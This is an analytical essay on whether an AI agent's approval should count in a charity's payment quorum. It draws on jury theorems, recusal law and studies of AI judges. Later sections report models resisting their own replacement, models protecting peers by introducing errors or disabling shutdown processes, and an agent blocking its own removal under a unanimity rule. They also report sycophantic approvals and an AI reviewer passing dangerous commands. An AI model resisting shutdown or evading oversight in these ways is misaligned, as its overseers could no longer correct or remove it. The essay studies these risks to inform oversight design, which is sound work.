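Keeping humans in the quorum does not always reduce false approvals. If the AI wrongly approved fewer than about 1.2% of bad requests, it would make fewer false approvals alone than in a 2-of-3 quorum with two humans who each wrongly approved 10%. The humans would outvote it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. A human minimum would then have to be justified by something other than average accuracy, such as the risk of capture or the need for somebody to be accountable.

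### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual mathematical argument for deciding in groups comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. Suppose a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, then the majority's probability of being right rises as the group grows through odd sizes, and approaches 1. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), many AI systems that combine several judgements rely on this result.

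The 2.8% in the example illustrates this theorem. When three signers are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, and with five signers that falls to about 0.9%. The theorem doesn't directly cover 5-of-7, which requires more than a simple majority.

An AI seat puts both assumptions in some doubt. Competence is hard to judge, because a signer can be right most of the time and still be useless. If one request in a hundred is bad, an agent that approves everything is right 99% of the time. A human who approves 95% of good requests and refuses 90% of bad ones is right only about 95% of the time. The agent has the higher overall accuracy but never catches a bad request. A quorum therefore needs signers who are competent on the bad requests in particular, which is close to what the encyclopedia calls conditional competence. An AI's average accuracy on ordinary invoices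 is weak evidence of that.

I think the signers' lack of independence is the more serious problem. They can make the same mistakes without speaking to each other, because they look at the same evidence. If the agent and both directors read the same forged invoice, a good forgery is more likely to fool all of them.

To see how much this matters, keep each signer's average error rate at 10%, but suppose one forgery in ten is very good and fools each signer 55% of the time, while the rest fool each signer 5% of the time. Even if the signers judge each forgery separately, the results are much worse than before:

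| Rule, all signers equally fallible | Bad requests approved if errors are independent | Bad requests approved with some very good forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Both directors | 1% | 3.3% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The compulsory AI now only halves the directors' false approvals, instead of cutting them by 90%. On the very good forgeries, a majority of three is wrong about 57% of the time, slightly more often than a single signer, because Condorcet's result reverses when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. The encyclopedia describes this as a tension between the assumptions of independence and competence. Independence is plausible only if we hold the shared circumstances fixed, such as the quality of the forgery, but in some of those circumstances the members are no longer competent.

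Signers can also copy each other. In a classic model mentioned in the encyclopedia, each member copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose a captured agent always signs, and each director copies it half the time and otherwise judges alone. Each director then approves 55% of bad requests, so even under a rule that requires all three signatures, 30% of them pass, compared with 1% if both directors always judged alone.

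Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, accept that real AI advisers are rarely independent or equally accurate. They point out that advisers with similar errors can be unanimously wrong more often than independent advisers would be, and that a user who sees only the votes can't tell whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong.

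A majority is also less likely to be right when the vote is close. In one of their examples, fourteen independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, and their majority is right 93.8% of the time. If the vote is 8–6, that falls to 84.5%. Similarly, if three independent signers are each right 90% of the time, on good and bad requests alike, they are right 99.9% of the time when they all agree. When they split 2–1, the majority is right only 90% of the time, which is no better than one signer alone. The charity's account releases the money after two signatures, so nobody learns whether the other director would have refused. For a $600,000 payment, it would be worth asking her anyway.

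## Is lack of objectivity a good reason to exclude an AI?

To decide whether a third signer is worth having, the charity needs to know how often that signer approves bad requests and how often it approves the same bad requests as the directors. It doesn't need to know why the signer makes those mistakes. Anyone who would exclude the agent for lack of objectivity must think that the reasons for its mistakes matter too, or that they predict the error rates.

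### The argument

Set out in premises, the argument is:

1. An approval should count towards the threshold only if the other members can rely on the signer to judge requests on their merits.
2. Nobody can rely on an AI to do that.
3. So an AI's approval should not count.

The argument from lack of objectivity is a reconstruction, as no published text seems to make it in these terms. The designs that refuse AIs a seat are justified on other grounds. Schrock wants to know which accountable human approved an action, so his protocol would exclude even an AI with perfect judgement.

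Some proposals assume the opposite of premise 2. *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes running an online organisation by AI vote and describes the result as "unbiased". Each agent simulates the outlook of one group of stakeholders, and the organisation adopts the agents' combined verdict without human review. But an agent built to reproduce a group's outlook has a leaning by design, so "unbiased" can mean at most that the agents' leanings balance.

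In *Bit-politeia* (2026), members of a research community may act only through AI agents, which are supposed to filter out their members' biases and conflicts of interest. The agents' first objective is to promote global science and innovation, and their second is the community's prosperity. These objectives bias the agents too, but members can at least see what the objectives are.

### Four ways to lack objectivity

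The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* (2014) describes objectivity in science as freedom from influences such as particular perspectives, value commitments, community bias and personal interests. Philosophers disagree about whether these have anything in common. According to the entry's current version, Heather Douglas thinks the concept has several senses with no shared core, and Ian Hacking would rather stop using the word and ask whether we have controlled specific sources of error.

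Hacking's advice suits the quorum well. An AI signer might fail to judge on the merits for at least four reasons:

- It has a stake, because the decision would shut it down, replace it or change its powers.
- It has a leaning, because training has made it systematically too ready to approve or refuse some kinds of request.
- It has a dependence on a developer or operator with interests of its own.
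- It has a narrow view, because it knows only what the initiator has supplied.

An AI has a stake in this sense if its approvals would change when the decision concerns the AI itself, even if it doesn't want anything. Researchers can test for that without settling whether a model has desires.

An agent can lack independence without being dishonest. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) warns company directors that a vendor's software may optimise for the vendor's commercial interests, which can differ from the company's. For example, if the charity's agent came from a payments firm that earned a fee on each transfer, the charity would have reason to ask how the firm had trained it.

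According to the encyclopedia, Inkeri Koskinen holds that we talk about objectivity only when the risk of error comes from human failings. If faulty equipment ruins an experiment, we discard the result without calling the equipment biased. Taken literally, her account implies that an AI can malfunction but cannot lack objectivity. However, much of a model's leaning comes from text that people wrote and choices that developers made, so human failings may be involved. The charity shouldn't count unreliable approvals, whether the problem is called a malfunction or a lack of objectivity.

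### The rule against judging one's own case

The closest legal principle to this argument is that nobody may be a judge in their own case. Orth (2023) finds it in the Corpus Juris Civilis, the compilation of Roman law, and notes that lawyers regard the right to an impartial judge as self-evident.

The English courts have applied the rule strictly. In 1852 the House of Lords held that the Lord Chancellor should not have sat in a canal company's case because he owned shares in the company. Nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. In 1923 a court quashed a motorcyclist's conviction over an accident because the magistrates' clerk belonged to a law firm acting against the motorcyclist over the same accident. The clerk was only an adviser, and the magistrates had not consulted him. Courts phrase the test for apparent bias as either a "reasonable suspicion" or a "real likelihood" of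 bias, and neither requires proof of actual bias.

By that standard, an AI should not vote on its own shutdown even if no experiment has shown that it would vote badly. The courts are strict partly to maintain public confidence in them, which matters less for a charity's bank account. But the charity, like the courts, would find actual bias very hard to prove in a single case.

Flanagan (2007), in *Scalia, Hamdan and the Principles of Subject Matter Recusal*, points out that lawyers usually trace judicial impartiality to the maxims that no one may judge their own case and that a judge must hear both sides. An AI with a stake in the decision breaks the first, and an AI that has read only the initiator's documents breaks the second.

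When a judge has a stake in a case, the usual remedy is recusal from that case, and the judge keeps hearing others. UK company law has a similar rule. Under *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008* (2008), a director with an interest in a proposed transaction with the company does not count towards the vote on it, or towards the minimum number of directors needed for a decision. The shareholders can waive this rule, and it doesn't apply if the interest is unlikely to create a conflict.

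The own-case rule is also less absolute than it sounds. Vermeule (2012) calls it a "misleading half-truth" in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, because public law often makes institutions the judges of their own powers, sometimes for good reason. He weighs impartiality against expertise, independence and an institution's ability to act energetically. He also discusses judges' salaries and the rule of necessity, which lets judges decide a case that affects them all because nobody else can.

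Necessity is rarely a reason to give the charity's agent a counted vote, since the two directors can decide without the agent. Expertise might be a reason, because the agent may know better than anyone what its permissions allow, but it can explain this to the directors without a counted vote.

### Three decisions

How much each defect matters depends on the decision. Suppose the charity has to decide on three requests. One is a routine invoice from a contractor. Another would let the agent spend $5,000 a day without approval, up from $100. The third would shut the agent down or retrain its model, because a director thinks the agent has become careless.

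| Possible defect | Contractor's invoice | Higher spending limit | Shutdown or retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Normally none | Direct | Direct |
| Leaning | Serious if it favours convincing paperwork | Serious if it favours speed over caution | Serious, since the leaning may be the fault in question |
| Dependence | Matters if the developer or operator has ties to the contractor | Matters if either gains from heavier use of the agent | Matters, since the developer may lose a customer |
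| Narrow view | Serious if it sees only the invoice | Serious if it doesn't know of past misuse | Serious if it doesn't know what the director has found |

For the invoice, the own-case rule gives no reason to exclude the agent, unless the agent also drafted the payment. The concerns are its leaning and its narrow view. The charity can partly address the narrow view by giving the agent the original contract, the bank's records and the site manager's report, provided the initiator can't edit them. Even so, *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a paper on democracy in online organisations, notes that agents confined to one organisation's systems may miss changes in the world outside. For example, a director might have heard over lunch that the contractor had gone bankrupt.

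Humans can also have a narrow view. Schrock warns that a malicious service could show each approver a different version of the request, and suggests showing later approvers what earlier ones decided. This would make the deception harder, but it would also make it easier for approvers to copy each other's mistakes.

The agent has a direct stake in the spending limit, which is more serious because the owners of a Safe account also approve changes to the threshold. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the agent and one deceived director could lower the threshold to one, and the agent could then pay anyone without a human signature. Since a vote to change the threshold could remove every protection that the human majority provides, it's hard to see why the agent should have any part in it.

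In a vote on its own shutdown, the agent can do harm by refusing to sign, whereas the usual danger is that it signs. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the directors can remove the agent if they agree. If they disagree, a director who has found a fault needs the agent's signature to act on it. Under a rule that requires all three signatures, the agent could block its own removal indefinitely. A compulsory AI signature is safer than a replaceable human one for a large payment, but it is the worst arrangement for a shutdown.

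The directors may also depend on the agent for evidence about the agent. Shankar S discusses this problem in *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Many human oversight schemes call in a person when a model reports low confidence, so they miss cases where the model is confidently wrong. He proposes checking whether the signal to intervene, the information the human sees and the power to override are each independent of the system. If the charity's agent wrote the summary of its own mistakes, the directors' information would not be independent of the agent, even though they held both of the votes that counted.

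### Humans are partial too

The most obvious objection to the argument is that human signers aren't objective either. Resnick (2026) makes the same point about company boards in *The Independence Illusion*. Directors seldom get a seat without management's approval, and they belong to the same social circles as the managers they are supposed to monitor.

One of Resnick's examples is Block's board, which approved paying $300 million for a struggling music service owned by Jay-Z, a friend of Jack Dorsey. A court conceded that the deal was by all accounts terrible, but dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit because friendship alone does not disqualify a director. In another case, Delaware's Supreme Court thought that owning a private plane with an interested party was enough to put two directors' independence in doubt. Resnick concludes that judges have no consistent way of telling which friendships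 matter.

Resnick is defending a proposal by Li (2024), in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, to let AI systems serve as independent directors. Li expects a mixed board to have fewer imperfections than a purely human one, though she lists bias and an "illusion of objectivity" among the likely criticisms. Resnick accepts that an AI may carry its designers' biases, but he replies that people can audit and correct those biases, which they cannot do with a friendship.

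This objection defeats premise 1 as written. If only objective signers could hold keys, the charity would have no signers. The encyclopedia describes Theodore Porter's view that officials adopt numbers and fixed procedures when the public doesn't trust their judgement. Similarly, the charity requires two signatures because it doesn't fully trust either director, so it can't reasonably demand that the agent be beyond suspicion.

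Lack of objectivity could still be a good reason to exclude an AI if its partiality is worse than a human's, or harder for a quorum to handle. There are several reasons to think it is, some stronger than others.

People understand human interests fairly well. The finance director can declare that her brother owns the contractor's firm, and her colleagues will know roughly what to expect from her on that firm's invoice. An agent can't make a comparable declaration. It could describe its leanings, but the description would come from the same system whose judgement is in doubt.

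Human signers can also be punished for misconduct. Bucci, Caballero and Karp observe in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that nobody can sanction an agent itself for misdeeds, only the person or institution behind it. Fear of dismissal or prosecution may keep a biased director honest even when disclosure doesn't. This difference is important, but fear deters her only if somebody is likely to catch her, and the directors in Resnick's examples don't seem to have been very afraid.

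An AI's leaning can also affect many more organisations than a person's. A director who favours her brother's firm endangers one charity, but if a widely used model underrates one type of forgery, every organisation that relies on the model has the same weakness. A forger who discovers that weakness can exploit it repeatedly. Shankar similarly argues that if many banks rely on one model's confidence scores for oversight, a fault in the model can stop them all from noticing its errors at the same time.

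Resnick's reply about patching is partly persuasive here, since a correction can reach every copy as easily as the fault did. But someone has to find the bias before anyone can patch it, and the developer who supplies the patch may be the party the AI depends on. Resnick's complaint about how boards choose directors also applies to AI. A manager who wants an agreeable signer can try a dozen models on last year's decisions and keep the one that approved the most, which would be harder to do with human candidates.

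So the comparison doesn't clearly favour humans or AIs on ordinary payments. A human's partiality is probably easier to anticipate and deter, but an AI's is easier to measure and correct. Which of these matters more depends on how partial the AI is in practice, and finding that out takes experiments.

### Objectivity and independence

Another objection is that a quorum needs members with different biases more than it needs unbiased members. To assess this objection, we have to distinguish objectivity from two kinds of independence.

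Daly's *Administrative Law Values III* quotes the legal distinction between impartiality, which is how a tribunal approaches its cases, and independence, which is the institutional structure that secures its impartiality. An agent that has judged every invoice fairly is impartial, but it is not independent in this legal sense if the head of operations controls its server and could change the agent at any time.

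Condorcet's theorem assumes statistical independence, which is different from both impartiality and freedom from anyone's control. An agent could have both of those qualities and still make the same mistakes as the directors.

Statistical independence can matter more than objectivity. Suppose a charity receives 100 forged invoices, and a director and an AI must both sign an invoice before the charity pays it. The director misses ten forgeries. A fairly accurate AI misses only five, but they are all among the director's ten, so the charity pays five forged invoices. A more biased AI, which is far too trusting of fluent English, misses 20. If the director catches all 20, perhaps because she knows the suppliers, the charity pays none of the forged invoices, and the quorum is safer with the more biased AI.

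Real errors would never divide so neatly, and the result depends on requiring both signatures.

The philosophy of science offers some support for valuing difference. Helen Longino holds that a method of inquiry is objective to the degree that it permits "transformative criticism". In the encyclopedia's summary, her account requires avenues for criticism, shared standards, a willingness to change in response, and equal authority among qualified members. On this view, objectivity belongs mainly to the community, and individual members can be partial as long as others can challenge them. *Science's Objectivity Conundrum*, an article from IAPHS, an association of population health researchers, quotes her warning that assumptions everyone shares become invisible and so escape criticism.

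An AI might help here. The directors may both assume that a contractor they have used for ten years is honest, and an agent that has never met him could question the invoice. But Longino's conditions require much more than a variety of signers. In the charity's account, members sign separately, nobody has to give reasons, and a refusal changes nothing if two others approve. The agent's doubts would improve the decision only if the directors heard them and could respond. Her account is therefore a better argument for listening to an AI than for counting its signature. (Li also mentions the risk that an AI director would dominate board discussions, which would offend against equal authority.)

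*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) describes a design for authorising changes to AI systems in which a refusal from any evaluator with a veto blocks a change, as does a set number of ordinary refusals. If there are too few refusals to block the change and too few approvals to pass it, the system escalates the decision. Riskier changes may require more approvals, more varied evaluators or human review.

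A mixed quorum still doesn't guarantee useful variety. Bit-politeia proposes open models and public instructions partly to keep its agents' basic character consistent. This makes the agents easier to inspect but also likely to share blind spots. *Toward Web 4.0* treats the stability of voting among humans and AIs as an open problem, since the two have different information, costs and strategies. The charity would need evidence, beyond the fact that its agent is a machine, that the agent makes different mistakes from the directors.

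An agent's stake in the outcome also adds little useful diversity to the quorum's votes. If the agent votes against its own shutdown regardless of the evidence, its vote differs from the directors' but is no evidence of whether they are right.

### How far recusal goes

Recusal removes much of the original reason for excluding the agent. If the agent takes no part in decisions about its own permissions, shutdown and retraining, its stake in them is no reason to stop it from helping to authorise payment of the contractor's invoice. It can keep its key, as a company director with a conflict of interest keeps a seat on the board.

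The hard part is deciding when the agent should stand aside. Bassett and Perschbacher (2014), in *Perceptions of Justice*, complain that a judge accused of bias is usually the first to rule on the accusation, and often the last, which makes them a judge in their own case. The charity would repeat this mistake if it let the agent decide which requests are about the agent itself. The directors could instead list the decisions from which the agent is excluded, and the agent should have no vote on changes to that list.

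Some conflicts of interest would still go unnoticed. The contractor's $600,000 job might be to audit the agent or to build a system that replaces it. An invoice might come from the agent's developer. A list of excluded payees would cover the developer's bills but not those of its subsidiaries, and no list could include every indirect interest. The same is true for human directors, although their colleagues have more experience of spotting these conflicts.

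Recusal does not address bias or a narrow view, since these affect ordinary payments too. It addresses an agent's dependence on its developer or operator only when that party's interest in a particular decision is known. An agent that trusted polished invoices too much would have to recuse itself from all of them, which amounts to exclusion.

### Other grounds for exclusion

Self-approval, capture and accountability may be better reasons than lack of objectivity to exclude an AI, because each would apply even to an AI with excellent judgement.

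| Ground | Where it would exclude the AI | Could a change of design answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-approval | From actions it initiated | Yes, if someone else proposes them |
| Capture | From actions where a false approval would be costly | Partly, if its signature is only ever additional to the humans' |
| Accountability | From every action | Partly, if named humans supply the full threshold |

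Self-approval is the narrowest of these, since it covers only the agent's own proposals. Capture is a broader worry, and it can happen even if the AI has no bias of its own. The agent might judge thousands of invoices impeccably until someone changes its instructions. Its past objectivity is then of limited use as evidence, because the attacker chooses when the good behaviour ends. The risk of capture seems a stronger reason than any general leaning to stop the agent's signature from replacing a human's on large payments. It is a weaker reason to refuse an agent's signature that is added to the human threshold.

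Lack of accountability is the most widely applicable reason to exclude an AI. Rhee argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that nothing should run a business if the law cannot subject it to duty and accountability. He is writing about managers, who have far more discretion than someone who signs or refuses one payment, and the legal position of an AI signer is a separate matter. But his concern also applies to signers, because if the charity counts the agent's signature in place of a director's, one fewer person has to answer for the payment. That is a reason to exclude the agent even if it makes fewer mistakes than the director, though people who care mainly about losses may think the extra accuracy matters more.

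The objectivity argument survives in a more modest form:

1. An approval should not count when the signer, or whoever controls the signer, has a stake in the decision.
2. An AI or whoever controls it has a stake in decisions about its powers, its shutdown or retraining, and its controller's interests.
3. So the AI's approval should not count in those decisions.

This version doesn't assume that AIs are less objective than people, and it treats the charity's agent much as company law treats an interested director. It would take away the agent's vote on the spending limit and the shutdown. For ordinary payments, the argument needs evidence that the agent wrongly approves too many payments, or that it approves the same forgeries as the directors. Without evidence either way, the charity has good reason not to let the agent's approval replace a director's, because it can't get the money back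 from a forger. But the charity has this reason because it doesn't know what errors the agent makes, and good enough results in tests on forged invoices could remove it.

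## What do tests show about AI systems as judges and approvers?

There is very little published evidence on how often AI agents approve forged invoices. Newport Pembury, a firm that sells finance services, showed AI reviewers five sets of payment papers, three of which had planted faults, such as an invoice dated before the supplier legally existed. The reviewers caught all three faults in every set-up, but those told to assume something was wrong also rejected both genuine payments. The firm ran the test once and doesn't claim to have measured an error rate.

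Researchers have run much larger tests on other tasks, including grading answers, choosing products and approving computer commands. The charity has to work out what the results imply for invoices.

### Do models favour their own work?

An agent that judges a payment it drafted might rate the draft too highly. This would be an example of self-preference, a model's tendency when judging to rate its own outputs above equally good ones from elsewhere. In an early study from 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models comparing summaries tended to choose their own. But a strong model may choose its own answers because they are better.

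One way round this is to measure quality independently. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a model gives its own response with an independent "gold" judgment of it, and counts only the difference as bias. For a maths problem, the correct answer can serve as the independent measure.

Even this can exaggerate the bias. Suppose a judge has got a maths problem wrong and must choose between its own answer and a correct one. If it chooses its own, it may be favouring itself, or it may just not understand the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. Because the problem is equally hard in both cases, any extra support the judge gives its own wrong answer is self-preference.

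For example, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave 58 wrong answers in a multiple-choice exam. When it compared these with correct answers, it chose its own wrong answer with an average probability of 65%. When the wrong answers came from other models, it chose them with a probability of about 42%. Only the difference, 23 percentage points, counts as self-preference.

Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the bias that earlier methods measured remained after this correction, and about half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect. GPT-4 was more likely to choose an inferior news summary written by another model than one it had written itself. Some of the larger models still favoured themselves, especially in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Most of the 16 models were small or date from 2024 or earlier, so the study doesn't show how often a current agent would favour itself.

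An AI judge's scores may depend more on who is labelled as the author than on who the author was. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that judges stopped favouring their own work when they had no indication of whose work they were scoring. They gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as someone else's, even when the labels were false. The charity could therefore leave the drafter's name off a payment request, although this won't help if the agent still has its own draft in its working memory.

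These results don't make self-approval safe. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) discusses a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues in which models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. Most of the models relied more on passages they had written themselves. But a model's own passage repeats what the model already believed, so the experiment can't show whether the models favoured their own text or agreed with their own beliefs. Likewise, if the charity's agent misread the invoice when it drafted the payment, it will probably misread it again when it signs, even if it has no self-preference.

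### Do models favour text written by AI?

A forger can easily have a language model write the invoice's covering letter. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether AI judges favour text written by a model. They collected descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one description by a person and others by five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The same models then chose between items using a human description and an AI one.

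To check whether the AI descriptions were simply better, the researchers also asked people to choose between descriptions without knowing who had written each one. For products, the models chose the AI version 26 to 59 percentage points more often than people did. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

The results for scientific papers were less clear. In the preprint *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), a small group of research assistants also chose GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time, so the models may have been responding to better writing. Comparing models with people also shows only that their preferences differ, and Laurito and colleagues concede that models might conceivably be better at choosing products.

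The models didn't need to recognise their own writing. Żatuchin reanalysed 21,828 of the choices and found that models favoured their own text over other models' text by only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The reanalysis would probably have detected an effect of about 3.4 points or more. If this shared preference extends to invoices, a forger doesn't need to know which model the charity uses.

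Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, questions whether this bias is about identity, because nobody told the models who had written each description. The bias may instead be towards a certain style. The distinction matters for the claim that AI discriminates against people, but a forger with a well-written letter benefits in both cases. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, raise a similar concern about recruitment, where applicants and employers may both use language models.

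### When the decision is about the AI itself

There is now some evidence that many AI models would vote badly on their own replacement, though the case for recusal didn't depend on it. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models 1,000 decisions about whether to replace one AI system with another. The new system always had the higher average test score, by up to five percentage points.

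Each model made every decision twice, once as the installed system and once as the proposed replacement. The scores were the same both times, so the model's recommendation should have been too. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the installed system when it was that system, but replacing it when the model was the replacement. They didn't need to know the right answer to do this.

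Reversal rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%. GPT-5.1 reversed itself in 20.3% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 61.3%, so a good result for one version of an agent is weak evidence of how the next will perform.

Reversals were most common when the new system was less than two points better. Models often mentioned switching costs that weren't in the scenario when they played the installed system, but dismissed them when they played the replacement. Some of this caution was reasonable, since models in a neutral role also tended to keep the old system when the gain was small. With larger gains, models in the neutral role favoured replacement, but the most biased models still resisted it when they played the installed system. Even in a variant where the installed system was a known security risk, six models reversed themselves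 in 31% to 78% of cases.

An agent that refuses to approve its own replacement can give reasons that sound sensible, and the charity's directors won't see what it would have recommended in the other role.

A low reversal rate doesn't prove good judgement either. In a test with real product names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any rival, including some with lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Google's own Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%, although Claude scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is some evidence that a model may favour its developer's products, though Migliarini and colleagues can't say whether the developer intended it.

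There is reasonable dispute about what such tests measure. A model told that it is the replacement may argue for the replacement as a lawyer argues for a client. When the researchers told one Qwen model to accept replacement, its rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1%, so instructions certainly matter. The researchers also acknowledge that the scenarios are stylised and that some models may recognise that they are being tested. Rajamanoharan and Nanda raised a similar objection to Schlatter and colleagues' 2025 report of models resisting shutdown, arguing that conflicting instructions could explain the behaviour. For a quorum, the cause of an agent's behaviour matters less than how it votes, so an agent that is only playing a role still has a stake in the decision.

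Models may also protect each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model it tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect itself and other models, for example by introducing errors or disabling shutdown processes. Toback (2026) writes in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* that the scenarios involved a fictional company called OpenBrain, which told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. The finding that every model did this at least sometimes doesn't establish how often they would do it in a real company. Still, the charity would lose little by excluding its agent from votes on other AI systems as well as votes on itself.

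### How far a requester can push the verdict

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe, even when the user is wrong. The charity's agent might be about to refuse a forged invoice, then approve it after reading a director's note: "I've checked this one and it's fine."

The director's seniority might not matter much. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's wrong opinion swayed models regardless of the expertise the user claimed, and that "I believe" swayed them more than "they believe". Models sometimes give way even when the user states no opinion. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites 2024 work by Laban and colleagues in which the question "Are you sure?" led models to abandon correct answers.

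Other experiments suggest that authority does matter. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) tested five models and found that a wrong claim swayed them much more when several authorities endorsed it than when one did. Moving the claim from the beginning of the prompt to the end without changing its wording also increased deference in all five models, by up to 9.9 percentage points.

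*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) added misleading authoritative material to legal questions. As the share of this material rose from 20% to 100%, average accuracy fell from 35.7% to 14.8%, and larger models were misled more than smaller ones. One possible explanation for the conflicting results is that models give little weight to a person's claimed rank but rely on material that looks like an official source. If so, a forger would do better to cite a contract clause than to pose as a senior accountant. This is only a guess, because the experiments used different models and tasks.

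If the agent wrongly refuses a genuine invoice and a director explains the mistake, it should change its answer, so not every change is sycophantic. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* criticises studies that report a single "flip rate", because that rate combines changes for the better with changes for the worse. The charity would need to know how often an unfounded assurance turns a correct refusal into an approval.

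The wording of the question can also change the verdict, even without pressure from the requester. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) describes a test by Hwang and colleagues, who asked 14 AI judges positive and negative versions of the same question. Some models gave inconsistent answers as much as 66% of the time. The charity could ask its agent both "Is this invoice genuine?" and "Is this invoice forged?", and hold the payment if the answers conflict.

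### False approvals and false refusals

The closest large-scale evidence on approvals comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second AI model, instead of the user, approves or blocks the agent's commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this reviewer's error rates, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the reviewer with people. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports second-hand on a harder test with deliberately ambiguous permissions.

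| Test | Bad commands the AI approved | Harmless commands the AI blocked | Bad commands people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands, shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | No figure | 86.4% |
| 52 real commands that went beyond the user's instructions | 17% | 0.4% of a separate 10,000 | No figure |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Same 0.4% | No figure |
| 253 actions under ambiguous permissions | 81% | 19.8% | No figure |

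Anthropic paid professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced one ordinary permission request with a dangerous command. The testers blocked only about 17% of these commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a director considering a $600,000 payment would probably do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless commands.

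In the published counts, the testers and the AI both approved 110 of the 1,053 commands, or 10.4%, compared with about 9.5% if their errors had been independent. The AI blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the AI approved. Requiring both approvals would have cut the testers' false approvals from 86.4% to 10.4%, but would hardly have improved on the AI's 11%. This supports adding a compulsory AI signature when the humans are inattentive. It offers little support for Buterin's hope that each side will catch what the other misses, since the testers caught so little.

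Trained reviewers do much better. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared models with professional reviewers who decide whether online content breaks a platform's rules. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. The best single models did slightly worse than one trained person. A majority vote of three models came within 1.8 points of that person in one policy area and 0.6 in another, while a majority vote of three people beat the single reviewer by 3.4 and 2.7 points. So an AI signer could be better than a careless director but worse than a careful one.

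The 17% figure for real overreaching commands is probably more relevant to the charity than the 11%, because those commands weren't chosen to be obviously dangerous. But it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It might, for instance, treat permission for one action as permission for a similar one. An AI signer could make the same mistake by approving a contractor's second invoice because a director had approved the first.

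A reviewer can also make fewer false approvals by accepting more false refusals. Auto mode first runs a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking, then more carefully reviews whatever the filter blocked. The filter alone approves 6.6% of the overreaching commands and blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second review raises false approvals to 17% and lowers false refusals to 0.4%.

Suppose these rates applied to the charity's 1,000 requests for $600,000 each, of which ten are forged, and the AI decided alone. The second look would let through about one extra forgery and avoid about 80 false refusals. It would be worthwhile only if a false refusal cost more than about $7,800 to sort out. A setting that suits a programmer, who mainly wants fewer interruptions, could be much too lenient for a charity. Newport Pembury's sceptical reviewers were too strict instead, though there were far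 too few payments to measure the problem.

The reviewer's accuracy also depends on what information it sees. Anthropic hides the programming agent's explanations from the reviewer, partly because the reviewer did worse on the overreaching commands when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions. But more context helped in another test, in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial examples. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more facts about the systems it was protecting, and the reviewer's miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. An AI signer probably needs the contract and the bank records more than the initiator's argument for paying.

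Auto mode did much worse under ambiguous permissions partly because its design allows some file changes without review. But even among the actions that should have reached the reviewer, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones, according to BestHub. The test included many permitted and forbidden targets that were easy to confuse, so it doesn't measure the error rate in normal use, but it suggests that the reviewer is weakest when the limits of someone's permission are unclear. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

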